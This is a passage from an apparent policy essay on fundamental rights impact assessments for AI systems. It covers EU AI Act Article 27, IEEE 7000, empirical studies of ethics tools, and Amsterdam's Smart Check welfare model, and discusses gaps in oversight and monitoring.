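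Once the agency has finished the assessment, it must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The agency does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which it must abandon the system. The authority can separately investigate a system that threatens fundamental rights and order its withdrawal, but someone there has to read the results and decide to act.

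European data protection law is stricter on this point. If an organisation's data protection assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before processing the data, and the authority can forbid it. That law already applies to the welfare agency, while the new duty has been delayed.

The EU postponed the start of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The amending law (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a significant change in design makes the rules apply sooner. An agency that launched a fraud model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. The amendments also let organisations reuse relevant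 parts of their data protection assessments, which saves work but may encourage them to treat every right as a matter of privacy.

Even then, the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend largely on national rules. The Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed provisions, but Article 27 is not among them.

A bad assessment result can still give an agency good grounds to refuse a system. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law does not govern a public authority's decision not to use AI, or to assess it more deeply than Article 27 requires. If that is right, a supplier could not use the EU's internal market rules to challenge an agency that rejected its fraud-detection model. Two countries could then apply Article 27 to the same product and reach opposite decisions without breaking EU law.

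The Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for these assessments, and the Office was still drafting it in December 2025. Meanwhile, the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have written *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which takes public bodies through five phases. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues combine a questionnaire with a matrix in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* and try them on a case called LoanLens. Most of them work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which suggests that at least some companies are preparing to carry out these assessments.

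### IEEE 7000

In 2021, IEEE published standard 7000, a voluntary standard for teams that are still designing a system. A team starts by describing how people will use the system and who will be affected. It then looks for the values at stake by asking questions from three moral theories: what good and harm the system may do, how it may change people's character, and which duties it may violate. The team can add questions from a local ethical tradition, which partly meets the pluralists' demand for more than one starting point.

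Next, the organisation ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can check. For the fraud system, concern for claimants' security might lead to a requirement that payments continue until a caseworker has found evidence. The team looks for anything that could prevent the system from meeting this requirement, such as an old payment program that automatically stops payments when someone opens an investigation, and designs a remedy. Throughout, it keeps records that let others trace each requirement back to a value.

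This procedure comes closest to the translation of principles into practice that Mittelstadt wanted. But IEEE does not tell designers which measure of fairness to build in or which values to put first, so an organisation can follow every step and still rank savings above security.

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the value-finding step with ordinary product planning. Participants who used the moral theories thought of a wider range of risks and benefits. Spiekermann helped lead the work on the standard, so independent replication would be valuable. Like most of the foresight experiments, the study measured ideas rather than finished products.

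### Whether assessments change what people do

Writers on AI principles often cite a 2018 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues found that the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on decisions. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in 11 short scenarios, on subjects such as collecting users' data or reporting a problem, and told only some participants to consider the code.

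The result is good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. If the two groups were equal in size and a story had a yes-or-no answer, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 71 per cent in the share of participants giving one of the answers. It could easily have missed a shift from 50 to 58 per cent. Completing an assessment also differs from reading a general code, because it makes people look for facts about their own system.

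In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while using a dataset with ethical problems deliberately included. Eleven of them received a datasheet, a document that explains the data's origin and contents. Those engineers mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small, and noticing a problem is only the first step in solving it, but the result suggests that specific information about a system may help where a general code of ethics does not.

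Reviews of the wider literature find many tools and few tests of their effects. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) began with 181 documents and identified 38 assessment methods. The methods had much in common, but their designers did not fully agree on content, structure or implementation. Stahl and colleagues concluded that such assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion, which is a much more modest aim than turning principles into decisions.

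In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), Berman, Goyal and Madaio examined 37 publications that evaluated tools for responsible AI. Most of the evaluations measured whether people found a tool easy to use, and few measured whether it changed the system they were building. A welfare agency could therefore choose an assessment that its staff find easy to use without learning whether claimants will be any better off.

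*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, shows that practice fell far short of what was expected under the AI Act shortly after it passed. The report draws on 38 interviews with developers, users and experts about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

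The interviews show that organisations have a lot to learn. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research, but no matching improvement in assessments or remedies. The sample was small and the interviews ended in early 2025, long before the Article 27 duty was due to apply, so they do not show that the duty has failed.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications, provides rare evidence from a real welfare system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the city tested the model for bias, found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, and adjusted the training data. In a live pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, and the city ended the project. The safeguards worked in the end, but the decisive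 evidence came from the pilot, and officials were willing to give up a system they had spent years developing.

### Where the procedures fall short

None of these procedures contains a rule for deciding between conflicting principles. UNESCO acknowledges that openness about a system can compromise privacy, and says officials can use proportionality, which means choosing a method that suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, while respecting human rights. Proportionality rules out investigating more claims than the agency needs to train its fraud model fairly, but it does not settle whether equal treatment of two districts is worth the intrusion on honest people in the random sample. There may be good reasons not to decide such a question by formula, but the agency should at least have to record what it gave up and why, as teams do under IEEE 7000.

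Results also depend on who carries out the assessment. UNESCO asks whether accuracy, "or any other performance metric used", differs between groups. In the earlier example of two nationalities, a team that checked how often flags were right would find no difference, while a team that checked how often the model flagged honest people would find one. FRA found a similar problem at an earlier stage, when people interviewed about the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

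UNESCO and the Council of Europe respond by asking for varied teams whose members reflect on how their backgrounds may limit what they notice. The EU is relying more on its template, and FRA wants guidance for each field with practical examples. These steps should help people notice more. But a template standardizes only the questions, and the two fairness teams were already answering the same question. The template would do more good if it required agencies to report both fairness measures.

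The organisations that assess AI systems usually want those systems to go ahead. The welfare agency that expects to save money from its fraud model would judge the model's risks itself, and most suppliers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance. One practical reason for this is that staff know their own systems, and no regulator could examine every one from scratch. The AI Act also provides some outside scrutiny. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and, in some cases, ask for technical tests. Suppliers who decide that a system on the high-risk list is exempt must still register it and keep a written assessment that authorities can request. The preamble to the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, describes simpler registration, however.

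Scrutiny of these assessments will work only if oversight bodies have enough staff. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reports that some data protection authorities already struggle with their existing duties, and concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent, well-resourced oversight. Publishing the assessments would let journalists and claimants' groups do some of the checking. Public authorities will have to put a summary of their findings in an EU database, but the public will not be able to see entries on policing, migration and asylum.

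People affected by a system have little guaranteed say in any of these assessments. The AI Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says only that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders". Under HUDERIA, consultation is a matter of judgement. The network of Europe's national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public on the EU template itself. The usual reasons for not consulting are that it takes time and money, that some groups are hard to reach, and that a low-risk system does not justify the effort. These reasons are fair for a program that sorts an agency's post, but much weaker for one that decides which claimants to investigate.

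Consultation also does not give people control. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, then went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections. UNESCO's consultation plan includes a question about how much influence people's answers will have on the project, which could have made the situation clearer from the start.

The EU assessment has the strongest legal force but the weakest follow-up after launch. It applies to the first use of a system, and the organisation must update it when it considers that something has changed. Suppose the fraud model flags 500 people in its first year and 300 of the flags are right. Three years later, organised fraudsters have learned to avoid it, and only 100 of its 500 flags are right. The number of honest people under investigation has doubled from 200 to 400, although the agency has not changed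 the model or its procedures. Staff who looked only for changes they had made themselves would see no reason to update the assessment.

The written guidance from UNESCO and the Council of Europe is better on this point, because both tell teams to repeat the assessment regularly and the Council specifically mentions changes in people's behaviour. Other parts of the EU's AI Act do require suppliers and users to monitor high-risk systems, but that monitoring still needs to be connected to the assessment. An agency could do this by setting a figure in its original assessment, such as 250 honest people investigated in a year, that would automatically trigger a new one.

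General-purpose models are the hardest to fit into these procedures, which mostly start from a system's intended purpose. A company that releases a chatbot cannot list everything its customers will do with it. Suppose the welfare agency buys one to help caseworkers write letters, and some caseworkers start pasting in claims and asking which look suspicious. Any assessment the agency did would have covered writing letters, not detecting fraud.

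UNESCO addresses part of this problem by asking buyers which existing models a system relies on and what risks those models bring. In the EU, companies that develop general-purpose models have their own duties, and an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must then provide documents, explain known failures and allow access for testing. Under the 2026 amendments, a supplier is exempt from this obligation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company put this in its terms, an agency whose caseworkers used the chatbot to detect fraud would be responsible for the system without having the information needed to assess it. The agency could forbid this use, but it would first have to find out that it was happening.
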